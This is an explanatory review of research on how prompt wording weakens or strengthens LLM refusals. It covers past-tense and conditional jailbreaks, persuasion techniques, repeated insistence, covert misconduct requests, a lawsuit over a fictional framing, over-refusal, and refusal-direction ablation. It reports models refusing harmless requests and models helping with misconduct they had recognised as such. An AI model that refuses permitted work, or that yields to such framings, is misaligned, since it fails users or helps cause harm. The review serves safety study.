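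Few users would see all of this drift, because the full conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat. The early rounds are therefore the best guide to ordinary use. The researchers also put the role in the system message, the standing instructions that a developer writes, rather than in the user's message, and they chose familiar characters from film and television. A character like DAN is a much more direct attempt to change what the model refuses.

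### From the past tense to sentence form

The best-known result on tense comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They used a model to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, made 20 attempts at each, and counted a success if GPT-4 judged at least one reply to be a jailbreak. Against GPT-4o, the success rate was 1% for direct requests and 88% for past-tense ones. A single past-tense attempt succeeded 57% of the time, so much of the rise did not depend on the extra attempts. Under a stricter judge, the 88% rate fell to 65%.

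The future tense was less effective than the past tense on every model. Its success rate was 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the past tense reached 53%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models may see questions about the past as less harmful. Either would be a case of mismatched generalisation, in which safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do.

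They also showed that developers could train a model to refuse past-tense requests. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on a mixture of ordinary conversations and past-tense requests paired with a refusal, then tested it on 50 harmful requests left out of the training. When refusals made up 5% of the mixture, the success rate of past-tense requests fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%. With only 2% refusals, the model refused 6% of the harmless requests, but past-tense requests still succeeded 24% of the time.

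More than a year later, the gap was still there in leading models. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) wrote 60 requests about harms familiar in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes, exam cheating and tampering with electricity meters. They tested three models with each request in several tenses, in English and Hausa, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the replies. Across both languages and all three models, 40.0% of replies to present-tense requests were safe, compared with 15.6% for the past tense and 57.2% for the future tense. The table shows the percentage of safe replies in English.

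| Model | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7 | 16.7 | 63.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40.0 | 15.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7 | 8.3 | 41.7 |

The past-tense drop is large on all three models. The low figures for direct requests are more surprising, because most models in the 2024 study refused nearly all of them. The two studies used different requests, and Said and Sani used a strict scoring rubric, so their figures can't show whether models have become better or worse since 2024. They are more useful for comparing tenses.

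Even that comparison has a weakness, because changing the tense can change what is being asked. A question about how students cheated five years ago has a factual answer, but nobody knows how they will cheat ten years from now, so even a model that refuses nothing may give a vague reply that a judge marks as safe. The apparent caution about the future may partly reflect this lack of a definite answer. The effect also varied by language on GPT-5.1, where the future tense made almost no difference in English but raised the share of safe replies in Hausa from 30.0% to 56.7%.

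Results for other backward-looking frames are less consistent. *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (2026) reports that one retrospective frame succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o. In the same paper, two small GPT-5-family models always refused it at first, but some follow-ups succeeded.

Tense may also be only part of the explanation. The requests in the 2024 study began as commands, and rewording them in the past tense also turned them into questions. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) separated the two changes by rewriting the same 100 requests in seven other grammatical forms, including questions in the present, past and future, a plain statement, and a conditional. They tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

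On all 16 models, the conditional drew harmful answers more often than any other phrasing, including the past tense. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in ten tries was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for the conditional than for the command. Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three of the eight model families the gap between conditional and command was wider for the larger model.

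Klerings and colleagues looked more closely at a smaller model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. It answered none of the 100 harmful commands, but it answered 11 of the present-tense questions, 12 of the future ones, 17 of the past ones and 24 of the conditionals. So turning the command into a present-tense question accounted for most of the difference between commands and past-tense questions. With one reply per request, the gap between 11 and 17 could be chance. But in the 2024 study, questions about the future succeeded less often than those about the past on every model, so the past tense probably has some effect of its own.

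"Hypothetical" is evidently too broad a label to predict whether a model will be wary of a prompt. Said and Sani describe the future tense as a hypothetical framing and found more safe replies with it. The conditional, which is the usual grammar of a hypothetical, had the opposite effect in the other study, though the two studies tested different models.

Plain statements did not weaken refusals much. Gemma answered only two of the harmful ones. It also refused 30 of 100 harmless statements on sensitive subjects, compared with 25 harmless commands and only 8 harmless conditionals. Gemma therefore refused fewer harmless requests in the forms that let more harmful ones through, which suggests that grammar affects how readily the model refuses overall.

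Klerings and colleagues found that commands heavily outnumbered other sentence forms in three public collections of training data. Training on more varied sentences reduced the worst-case attack success rate from 85% to 8% without harming the model's general abilities. This fix is broader than adding past-tense refusals because it covers forms that nobody has yet identified as a problem.

### The story frame in court

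The clearest public dispute over fictional framing is the wrongful-death suit that Matthew and Maria Raine filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before his death.

In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT suggested the fictional framing itself. It offered to help if Adam was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", and added that it was there for him if his reasons were personal. The lawyers argue that this taught him how to get around the safeguards. According to the complaint, when ChatGPT responded to his next question with crisis resources, he said he was building a character, and it answered.

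OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that he found ways around the warnings, which according to Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide* included claiming to be building a character. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively and that they needed more context. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

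The two sides disagree about who was responsible. The family says the product suggested the story frame and then accepted it, while OpenAI describes the frame as a way around the product's warnings. Both accounts imply that the frame weakened a safeguard at least once.

It is harder to tell how much the fictional framing added. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT had answered similar questions without a story, and there is no comparison conversation in which the user never mentions a character. According to the complaint, Adam didn't ask for a story. He gave the character as his purpose for asking a factual question, and his earlier messages contradicted that purpose, as in the conversations that Schoene and Canca tested.

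The length of the conversations may also have mattered. Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said that the safeguards "work best in common, short exchanges" and can become less reliable in long ones. In the role-play experiment, by contrast, models grew more careful as the conversation continued, but that conversation was about shortbread or a character's favourite book, and the harmful question came without any build-up. The experiment did not test anything like Adam Raine's conversations, which returned to the same subject for months.

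## Do persuasion and repeated requests work the same way on every model?

Persuasion and repeated requests affect some models far more than others. In the largest experiment on persuasion, seven well-known techniques all made three models from different companies more likely to comply. Asking for less after a refusal increased compliance in some models and reduced it in others. When a user keeps insisting, some models always give in while others never do.

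### Seven principles of persuasion

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. One member of the team, the psychologist Robert Cialdini, sorts the ways people win agreement into seven principles.

For each principle, the team wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that left the principle out. Every prompt asked for help making one of six regulated substances. The team ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and version, for a total of 126,000. A language model then sorted the replies into refusal, partial compliance (some of the method, without key details) and full compliance. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026)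 reports that human raters checked a random 70 replies and that their scores closely matched the language model's.

The compliance rate, including partial compliance, rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. The table shows the percentage compliance rate for each principle, averaged over the three models.

| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Control | Persuasive |
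|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert's name | 25 | 35 |
| Commitment | An easier, related request that the model has already answered | 47 | 83 |
| Liking | Praise | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity | A favour done for the model | 24 | 31 |
| Scarcity | A time limit | 54 | 63 |
| Social proof | Other people doing the same | 57 | 76 |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23 | 45 |

Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a persuasion principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. This is good evidence that such techniques can work on models from different companies, but weaker evidence about which technique works best. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles because the effect of each depended heavily on how they worded it. The effect also varied with the model and the substance. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes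 one unity prompt that raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% on a single substance, a rise nearly three times the average for that principle.

Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, even though every row of the table used the same models and substances. That spread is slightly wider than the effect of any persuasion principle. The control for commitment was the plain request with nothing before it, and models complied with it 47% of the time. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all did worse. Naming an expert made the authority prompt more effective than its control, but on average it still worked less well than the plain request.

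Commitment also raised compliance by very different amounts on the three models. Jordan reports that compliance rose from 32.7% to 65.8% on GPT-5 mini and from 26.2% to 86.1% on Gemini 3 Flash, but by only 15.9 points on Claude Haiku 4.5, where four other principles had larger effects. He takes this as a sign that the best technique varies by model, but Haiku's smaller increase may simply reflect a higher starting rate. The three models averaged 47% on the plain request, so Haiku must have already complied about 82% of the time, and its rate could not have risen by more than about 18 points.

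The choice of substances also affects the result. Meincke and colleagues first tested every candidate, then chose from those that models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. This makes an effect easier to detect, since persuasion can't raise a compliance rate that is already 100%. But the 16-point rise therefore describes borderline requests, and the effect on requests that models reliably refuse could be much smaller. Which requests are borderline also depends on the model. When Jordan tried the six requests himself, GPT-5 mini refused five of them at least three times out of four. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger OpenAI model, refused only one that often, so for most of the requests there was no firm refusal for persuasion to overcome.

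Models sometimes identified a tactic in their reasoning. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that "compliance rates plummet" when this happens, and that they had needed subtler prompts for the newer models. The published increases in compliance therefore come from wordings that researchers had refined. An ordinary user's first attempt at flattery or urgency could easily be less effective, or make a refusal more likely.

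### Why the earlier study found a larger effect

The same team ran a pilot a year earlier, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), with 28,000 conversations on GPT-4o mini. According to the team's 2026 figures, persuasion raised compliance in the pilot from 33.4% to 72.1%. Knowledge at Wharton presents the new study's smaller effect as good news, a sign that newer models are harder to persuade.

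They may be, but the two results are not directly comparable. GPT-4o mini doesn't reason before it answers. In half of the pilot's conversations, users asked the model to insult them, and in the other half they asked how to make a regulated drug. The later study dropped the insults. The pilot also scored each reply as yes or no, used different prompts, and did not select its requests from a borderline band.

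Meincke and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger partly because insults are an easier kind of request. The pilot's results give little support for this, since persuasion raised compliance by 39 points for the insult and 38 for the drug. The choice of specific requests seems to have mattered more, because the average rise fell to about 28 points when the team added three more insults and two more drugs, still on GPT-4o mini.

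In a follow-up, Meincke and colleagues repeated the pilot on GPT-4o, a larger model of the same generation, using 49 pairings of a persuasion principle and a request. In 12 of them, GPT-4o complied every time without any persuasion. In another 10, it never complied, with or without persuasion. In the other 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. That 10-point rise is smaller than the one on the 2026 models, so the models' age alone can't explain the gap between the two main studies.

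Changes in neutral wording had even larger effects in the pilot than in the later study. GPT-4o mini insulted the user in about 2% of conversations with one control prompt and 90% with another, although neither was meant to persuade. Someone who tried only one prompt could have concluded that the model almost never insults people when asked, or almost always does.

### Insisting over several turns

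Each persuasive prompt in these experiments contained one request, but real users often keep asking. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated requests with simulated patients who wanted care that medical guidelines advise against: a CT scan for a migraine-like headache, antibiotics for viral sinusitis, or opioid painkillers for ordinary back pain. Nineteen models played the doctor, with the relevant guideline in their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patient and kept asking for ten exchanges, never accepting a refusal.

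Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in to the patient in all 75 of its conversations, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3 Mini never did. The patients used five tactics, including fear, stories about other patients, and studies they claimed to have read, but the average rate of giving in ranged only from 35.1% to 39.3% across them. In an analysis that adjusted for the tactic and the treatment, differences between models accounted for about 64% of the remaining variation.

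The small differences between tactics don't contradict the larger ones in the persuasion experiment, because patients in all five groups used the most obvious form of pressure, asking repeatedly. No patients asked once and then accepted the answer, so the study shows how models differ under ten rounds of pressure, but not how much the later rounds added to the first.

The treatment a patient requested mattered more than the argument they used. Models gave in on 44.0% of requests for scans and 27.2% of requests for opioids. GPT-5 turned down every patient who wanted opioids or antibiotics, but agreed to the scan in 52% of conversations. Peng and colleagues suspect that models respond more to vivid, immediate harms such as addiction than to the diffuse harms of an unnecessary scan, though their experiment wasn't designed to test that.

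Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested 60 models in several everyday scenes. Each scene had four scripted messages, which stayed the same however the model replied. In one scene, a user insists with growing contempt that five times nine is 54. In another, a user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take, and eventually says that their job depends on it. Parikh counted a model as folding if it gave up its position in any of the four replies.

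In Parikh's study, newer models gave in less often. The correlation between giving in and a public index of model capability was -0.64 on the first three scenes and -0.69 on six others, where -1 would mean that each more capable model gave in less than the one before. Peng and colleagues saw no consistent advantage for newer models, but they tested a third as many models and did not test the pattern formally. Parikh's evidence is stronger, especially as the trend also appeared among models from the same company, but it can't separate the effect of capability from that of age because the two rise together.

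Results also differed by company. On the six later scenes, Anthropic's models gave in in 7% of conversations, xAI's in 12%, OpenAI's in 38%, Google's in 44% and Meta's in 58%. These gaps probably overstate how much the companies' models differ in general, because Parikh kept only scenes on which models had disagreed in a trial run, and most of the difference came from one turn in one scene. Some of the scenes also have nothing to do with refusal, such as one in which a user wants encouragement to leave nursing school in the last semester and run an online shop.

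### Asking for less after a refusal

After a refusal, a user can also ask for less. Jordan tested this with 60 mild requests, each for one critical opinion about a type of real institution, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent about its known problems. In the larger version of that request, the user wanted a ranking of every agency, a declaration that the ranking was objectively correct, and an insult for anyone who disagreed.

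Nine models received each small question ten times in each of four conditions: on its own, after the larger version, after a neutral factual question about the same type of institution, and after a larger request on an unrelated topic. The table shows the percentage of times they complied with the small question in the first three conditions.

| Model | On its own | After a neutral question | After the larger version |
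|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |

Asking for the larger version first led four of the five Claude models to answer more questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered fewer, and the other two models showed no clear difference. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered a similar share of the questions when asked directly, but this approach raised Opus 5's share and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Size and newness don't explain the split either. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5 but its share rose less, and the most capable OpenAI and Google models in the test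 both answered fewer questions.

Part of the rise on Opus 5 occurred because the model often answered some of the larger request instead of refusing it outright, so it could already have given the user the name they wanted before they asked the small question. It answered the small question 42.3% of the time after a clean refusal, compared with at least 97% otherwise. When Jordan counted only the conversations with a clean refusal, the rise was still large, at 27 to 34 points depending on how he weighted the questions, but somewhat smaller than the headline figure.

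The larger request on an unrelated topic helps show the effect of retreating to a smaller version of the same request. Refusing the unrelated request raised later compliance on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, had no clear effect on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and lowered it on the other five models. On all nine, the related larger request led to more compliance than the unrelated one, although the difference was under one point on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Retreating therefore seems to help a little on every model, but on some models the effect of having just refused something outweighs it.

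Jordan suggests that models tend to stay consistent with their own previous turn. Most refusals of the small questions were on the grounds that the model would only be guessing. A model that has declined to give an objective ranking can still offer a hedged opinion without contradicting itself. This explanation fits the results, but he infers it from behaviour alone. It also doesn't explain why the reaction to an unrelated refusal differs so much between model families.

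None of the 5,400 replies that followed a larger request mentioned a persuasion tactic, so even the models that became less willing gave no sign of noticing one. The persuasion team's models sometimes named a tactic in their reasoning, but Jordan counted only final replies and would have missed this.

### Explanations in place of instructions

No model became clearly more likely to comply with a request after refusing a larger version of it. Jordan tested six models under the same four conditions, using requests from public safety benchmarks that a model had refused on some tries and answered on others. Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often after refusing the larger version, but with only 30 requests, the true effect could be zero.

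The most likely reason is the type of request. The opinion questions ask for a sentence of prose that nobody could use as a tool. Of the refused benchmark requests that Jordan's model classifiers agreed on, 91.7% asked for operational content, meaning something the user could apply directly, such as a procedure, a script or a template. Narrowing such a request doesn't change its type. In the lock example, a user who asks for a manual for every lock on sale, then for just one of them, is still asking for a manual, so the reason for the first refusal still applies.

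Jordan then had 265 borderline requests for operational content rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and tried each rewritten version four times. The models answered 263 of them all four times. He calculates that if the rewriting had made no difference, they would have done so for about 29 by chance.

The rewriting changed the request itself rather than its framing, so the 99% figure is not the success rate of a workaround. Someone who asks why cheap locks are easy to pick wants an explanation, and a good answer need not contain picking instructions. The judges also scored each reply against the rewritten request, so the 263 successes are explanations that the models gave to a user who wanted one. The scores don't show whether those explanations would satisfy someone who wanted the instructions.

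Jordan's experiment did not test rewordings that still asked for the same usable content, so some of the effect could come from the new wording. Jordan also left the most harmful benchmark requests out of the rewrites. Still, rewording would need an unusually large effect to explain nearly all of the 263, since none of the original requests had drawn an answer on every try.

A similar change in the request may explain an unusually uniform result on opinion topics. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick refused 29.8% of conversations in which users asked directly for its opinion, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 8.8%. When users argued for a position instead, every model refused at most 1% of the time. But these users were no longer asking for the same thing, since a model can reply to an argument, or even agree with it, without volunteering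 its own view.

### Why an easy first request had opposite effects

The two main experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether starting with something easy increases compliance. In the persuasion study, making an easier request first raised compliance from 47% to 83%. In Jordan's study, asking a neutral question first lowered compliance on all nine models, by about 18 points on average.

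Differences between models can't explain why the two studies disagree, because the three models in the persuasion study were also among Jordan's nine. Both teams used the same fixed version of GPT-5 mini, yet an easier request doubled its compliance in one study, and a neutral question cut it from 46.0% to 11.5% in the other. Compliance also moved in opposite directions between the studies for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

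The first requests were easy in different ways. Meincke and colleagues opened with a milder version of the request that followed, so the conversation already contained an example of the model complying with that kind of request. Jordan describes that first answer as scripted, meaning the model's compliance didn't depend on chance. He opened his own conversation with a neutral question about facts, such as which services advertising agencies usually offer, and then asked for a damning verdict on one agency. If models tend to continue as they began, the opening used by Meincke and colleagues makes compliance more likely, whereas Jordan's makes the model more likely to keep giving neutral facts.

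Jordan's finding that an innocent opening made models more careful also seems specific to his opinion questions. When he put a harmless question before the benchmark requests, compliance stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Scoring may account for some of the difference in size. The persuasion team counted partial answers as compliance, and GPT-5 mini scored the replies, including its own. Jordan counted a reply as compliance only if both judges found full compliance. But stricter scoring is unlikely to turn a large rise in compliance into a large fall.

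Consistency is a plausible explanation, but it is untested. Neither team tried both kinds of opening before the same request, a test that would show whether the result depends on the match between the first request and the second.

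## Why does wording matter when the model recognises the problem?

Chat models often carry out requests that they would label as wrong if asked to judge them. Judging a request and refusing it seem to be partly separate processes, and rewording the request can weaken the refusal while leaving the judgement mostly intact.

### Recognising misconduct and helping anyway

The best behavioural evidence concerns research misconduct. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) tested eight models on the 1,350 prompts of *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark they built with a colleague. It covers 270 research situations, each in five versions. Four ask for help with misconduct, in wording that ranges from overt to covert, and the fifth asks for legitimate help in the same situation. A covert request might ask the model to make a methods section more concise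 while leaving out that the training images were synthetic.

Each model judged in one conversation whether fulfilling a request would be misconduct, and responded to the same request in another. Covert wording lowered the recognition rate from 98% for the most overt requests to 91% for the most covert, but it lowered the refusal rate from 85% to 33%. Even when a model had recognised one of the most covert requests as misconduct, it complied 66% of the time.

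These averages combine models that behaved very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 5.9% of all the misconduct requests it had recognised, and GPT-4o complied with 72.5%.

The two conversations were separate, so the study can't show that a model recognised the problem while it was helping. The question about misconduct may itself have led the model to recognise a problem it would otherwise have missed. Meguimtsop and Acuna acknowledge this limitation.

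The models also labelled about a quarter of the legitimate requests as misconduct, yet refused only 2% of them. Some of the gap between judging and refusing may therefore come from a higher bar for refusal. A standard statistic called d-prime measures how well yes-or-no responses distinguish two groups, regardless of where the bar is set, with guessing scoring 0. Calculated from the published averages, d-prime is about 2.0 for the models' judgements of the most covert requests and about 1.6 for their refusals. The refusals therefore distinguished misconduct from honest work somewhat less well than the judgements did, but much of the 58-point gap reflects the higher bar. The calculation is rough because it pools eight very different models.

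### Which changes of wording mattered

Meguimtsop and Acuna then had a model rewrite some of the requests, changing one feature at a time. They kept 116 rewrites that passed their checks and gave the original and new versions to the same eight models.

| Change to the request | Prompts | Refusal before (%) | Refusal after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the act is acceptable instead of asking for it | 32 | 52 | 88 |
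| State the facts that the output would hide | 32 | 49 | 65 |
| State what the user stands to gain | 39 | 55 | 63 |
| Give better writing as the goal instead of misleading readers | 13 | 44 | 41 |

The largest effect, in the first row, comes from comparing two different tasks. In one, the user asks the model to write a misleading methods section, and in the other, the user asks whether such a section would be acceptable. The judges looked for either a refusal or meaningful help with misconduct, so a direct answer such as "no, that would mislead readers" probably counted as a refusal. The 88% is also close to the rate at which the models recognised misconduct when asked to judge it. The rewrite therefore seems to have tested recognition again instead of refusal.

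The second and third rows are better evidence about wording, because the user still wants the same text. Spelling out the hidden facts raised refusals by 16 points, and stating the motive raised them by 8. But both changes also give the model information that the original prompt may only have implied. The fourth row has too few prompts to show much.

Two system prompts had larger effects without any change to the user's words. One told the model to state first whether fulfilling the request would assist misconduct. The other listed ten principles of responsible research and told the model not to help anyone violate them. The first prompt raised the refusal rate from 58% to 87% for misconduct requests and from 2% to 6% for legitimate ones. The second raised those rates to 86% and 4%.

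The prompts made the models more selective as well as stricter. By the same rough calculation, d-prime for refusing the most covert requests rose from about 1.6 to 2.3 with either prompt. The prompts probably led the models to apply what they already knew about research ethics when deciding how to respond, rather than teaching them anything new, because giving them the principles before the judgement task had not improved recognition. The prompts worked much better on some models than on others. The first prompt raised DeepSeek V3.2's refusals of the most covert requests from 8.5% to 86%, but Llama 4 Maverick's only from 5.6% to 31.1%.

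### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes failures like these to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these aims can conflict. In the methods-section example, shortening a paragraph is ordinary editing, which the model's training strongly rewards. The omission is a reason to decline, but it is only a small part of the request. A more covert version looks even more like editing, so the model is more inclined to help.

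One possible reason for the past-tense results is mismatched generalisation, which arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can therefore understand a request in a form that its safety training rarely or never included, and answer it without its usual caution.

It is often hard to tell which explanation applies. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a harmful request disguised as an educational question to illustrate competing objectives. But the disguise could instead work because the safety training contained few classroom questions. The two explanations suggest different remedies. If coverage is the problem, adding examples in the missing form should help, as it did for past-tense requests. If the objectives conflict, developers have to decide how much helpfulness to give up.

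Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train for, and a more capable model understands more forms of text that safety training may have missed. *SciIntBench* supports a weaker version of this argument, since newer models did better but still complied more when the research misconduct was covert. Claude Sonnet 4.6's low compliance rate suggests that developers can narrow the gap a great deal, although the study doesn't show how Anthropic did it.

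Neither explanation accounts well for framings that make refusals more common, such as the political campaign in *DeflectBench*. Looking at what else a model learns from examples of refusals helps explain those.

### Harmless words that trigger refusals

When developers train a model to refuse a harmful request, the refusal applies to the whole request, including its harmless parts. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that the model comes to associate those parts, which they call refusal triggers, with refusing as well. One of their examples is a request for help making a fake testimonial video. Asking for help and making a video are both harmless, but both appear next to a refusal in the training data.

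To test this, Xue and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 already modified to refuse very little and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals. They also used GPT-4o to remove the harm from each training request while keeping everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally and securely.

After the training, the model refused 71% of these harmless versions, up from about 4%, even though ordinary harmless examples had 80% of the weight in training. The refusal rate was still 71% for close paraphrases, but it fell to 64% when the paraphrase could drop one detail and 45% when it could drop several. The loosest version of the filing-cabinet request asked only about obtaining documents safely in an office.

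These results directly explain over-refusal. They also suggest why a framing workaround might succeed, since a user who replaces the familiar parts of a harmful request removes some of the cues that lead the model to refuse. Xue and colleagues didn't test this, because every reworded request in their experiment was harmless. The looser paraphrases also slightly changed what was being asked, as well as the wording.

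To fix this, the team added the harmless versions to the training data, paired with helpful answers. With 248 of these examples, the model refused 21% of a set of ordinary chat prompts, compared with 57% when it was trained on about 22,000 general harmless examples instead. It also answered harmful requests slightly more often.

However, specific triggers can't be the whole explanation. With the general examples, the model also refused 96% of primary-school maths problems, which have little in common with break-ins or fake videos. Xue and colleagues point to words such as "drop" and "inject", which are ordinary in database work but alarming elsewhere. Such words may explain why the model refused database questions, but hardly why it refused maths problems. The training seems to have taught the model to refuse very broadly, and the matched examples taught it which requests not to refuse.

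The form of the refusals in the training data may matter too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, describe a prompt as the sum of two signals:

signal from the prompt = intended meaning + surface wording

They offer this as a way to think about the problem, since a real model doesn't divide a prompt so neatly. Safety datasets often begin each refusal with the same stock sentence, and the model can link that sentence to surface wording that harmful prompts share. Kim and Kim found that training on the reasons for refusing, without the stock sentence, reduced refusals of harmless requests while preserving safety.

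Chance in training also affects which wordings a model will answer. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models that had all received the same safety training, measuring how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. For two models built on the same pretraining run, these failure rates were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.984. When the pretraining data were the same but the run started from a different random seed, the correlation was 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.779. Knowing everything in the training data would therefore not be enough to predict which wordings a model will answer.

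### Measuring refusal inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it is about to refuse. This requires access to its weights, so the internal findings here come from open models. The experiments on refusal triggers and pretraining runs also used open models. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini appear only in the behavioural results, and their internal workings could differ.

As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers called an activation. The activation at the end of the prompt is especially useful because the model starts its reply from there. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses a standard method, published by Arditi and colleagues in 2024, to find the part of the activation that goes with refusing. The researchers give the model 450 harmful prompts and 450 harmless ones, record the activation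 at the last token of each, and average each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

difference = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

refusal direction = difference ÷ its length

Dividing by the length leaves a direction of length 1. To score a new prompt, a researcher multiplies each number in its activation by the matching number in the refusal direction and adds up the results. This sum is the activation's projection onto the direction. A high score means the activation resembles those of the harmful prompts. The simplest prediction rule is to predict a refusal whenever the score is above a set threshold.

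This invented example uses two numbers per activation instead of thousands. Suppose the activations average (5, 4) for harmful prompts and (2, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by the length gives a refusal direction of (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 and the harmless average scores 1.2. A threshold halfway between them is 3.7. The table shows how three versions of the lock question might score in a model that tends to treat the question as harmful.

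| Version of the lock question | Activation | Score | Predicted reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | (4, 3) | 4.8 | Refusal |
| Set in a short story | (4, 1) | 3.2 | Answer |
| With a claim of authorisation | (4, 4) | 5.6 | Refusal |

The framing changes the second number, which changes the score. The story lowers the score below the threshold, and the claim of authorisation raises it further above. A real model has no fixed cut-off, and a higher score only makes a refusal more likely.

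To test whether the direction affects refusals or only accompanies them, researchers change the activations while the model is running. They can add a multiple of the direction (steering) or subtract the activation's projection onto it, which makes the score zero. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing the direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, so something else produced the remaining refusals. The study's scores clearly separated harmful prompts that the model refused from harmless ones that it answered. However, harmless prompts that it wrongly refused scored much like those it answered, so a single threshold would have missed many of the wrongful refusals.

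### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama and Qwen models have one signal for how harmful they take a request to be and another for refusal. Early work had often assumed that the refusal direction measured both. The team compared two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's words and the end of the formatting that the chat software then adds before the reply.

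The most useful cases were the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. When the model answered a harmful request, the activation at the end of the user's words was close to those of other harmful requests, but the activation at the end of the formatting was closer to those of requests the model answered. The first activation therefore reflected whether the request was harmful, and the second reflected whether the model would answer or refuse.

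Zhao and colleagues computed a direction for harmfulness at the first position and compared it with the refusal direction. On Llama 2, they found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

They then tested whether the two directions had different effects. After a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The model normally answered "No". Steering it along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer as "No".

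This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that steering towards refusal leaves the model's judgement unchanged, because "No" is also a typical word of refusal. When a reader raised this in the comments on the researchers' post about the study, the researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to work shallowly, by making words of refusal more likely. Steering along it could therefore have produced a "No" whatever the model judged.

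The refusal signal was weaker for the jailbreak prompts than for plain harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some jailbreaks. In the invented example, the first number would track harm and stay at 4 while the framing changed the second.

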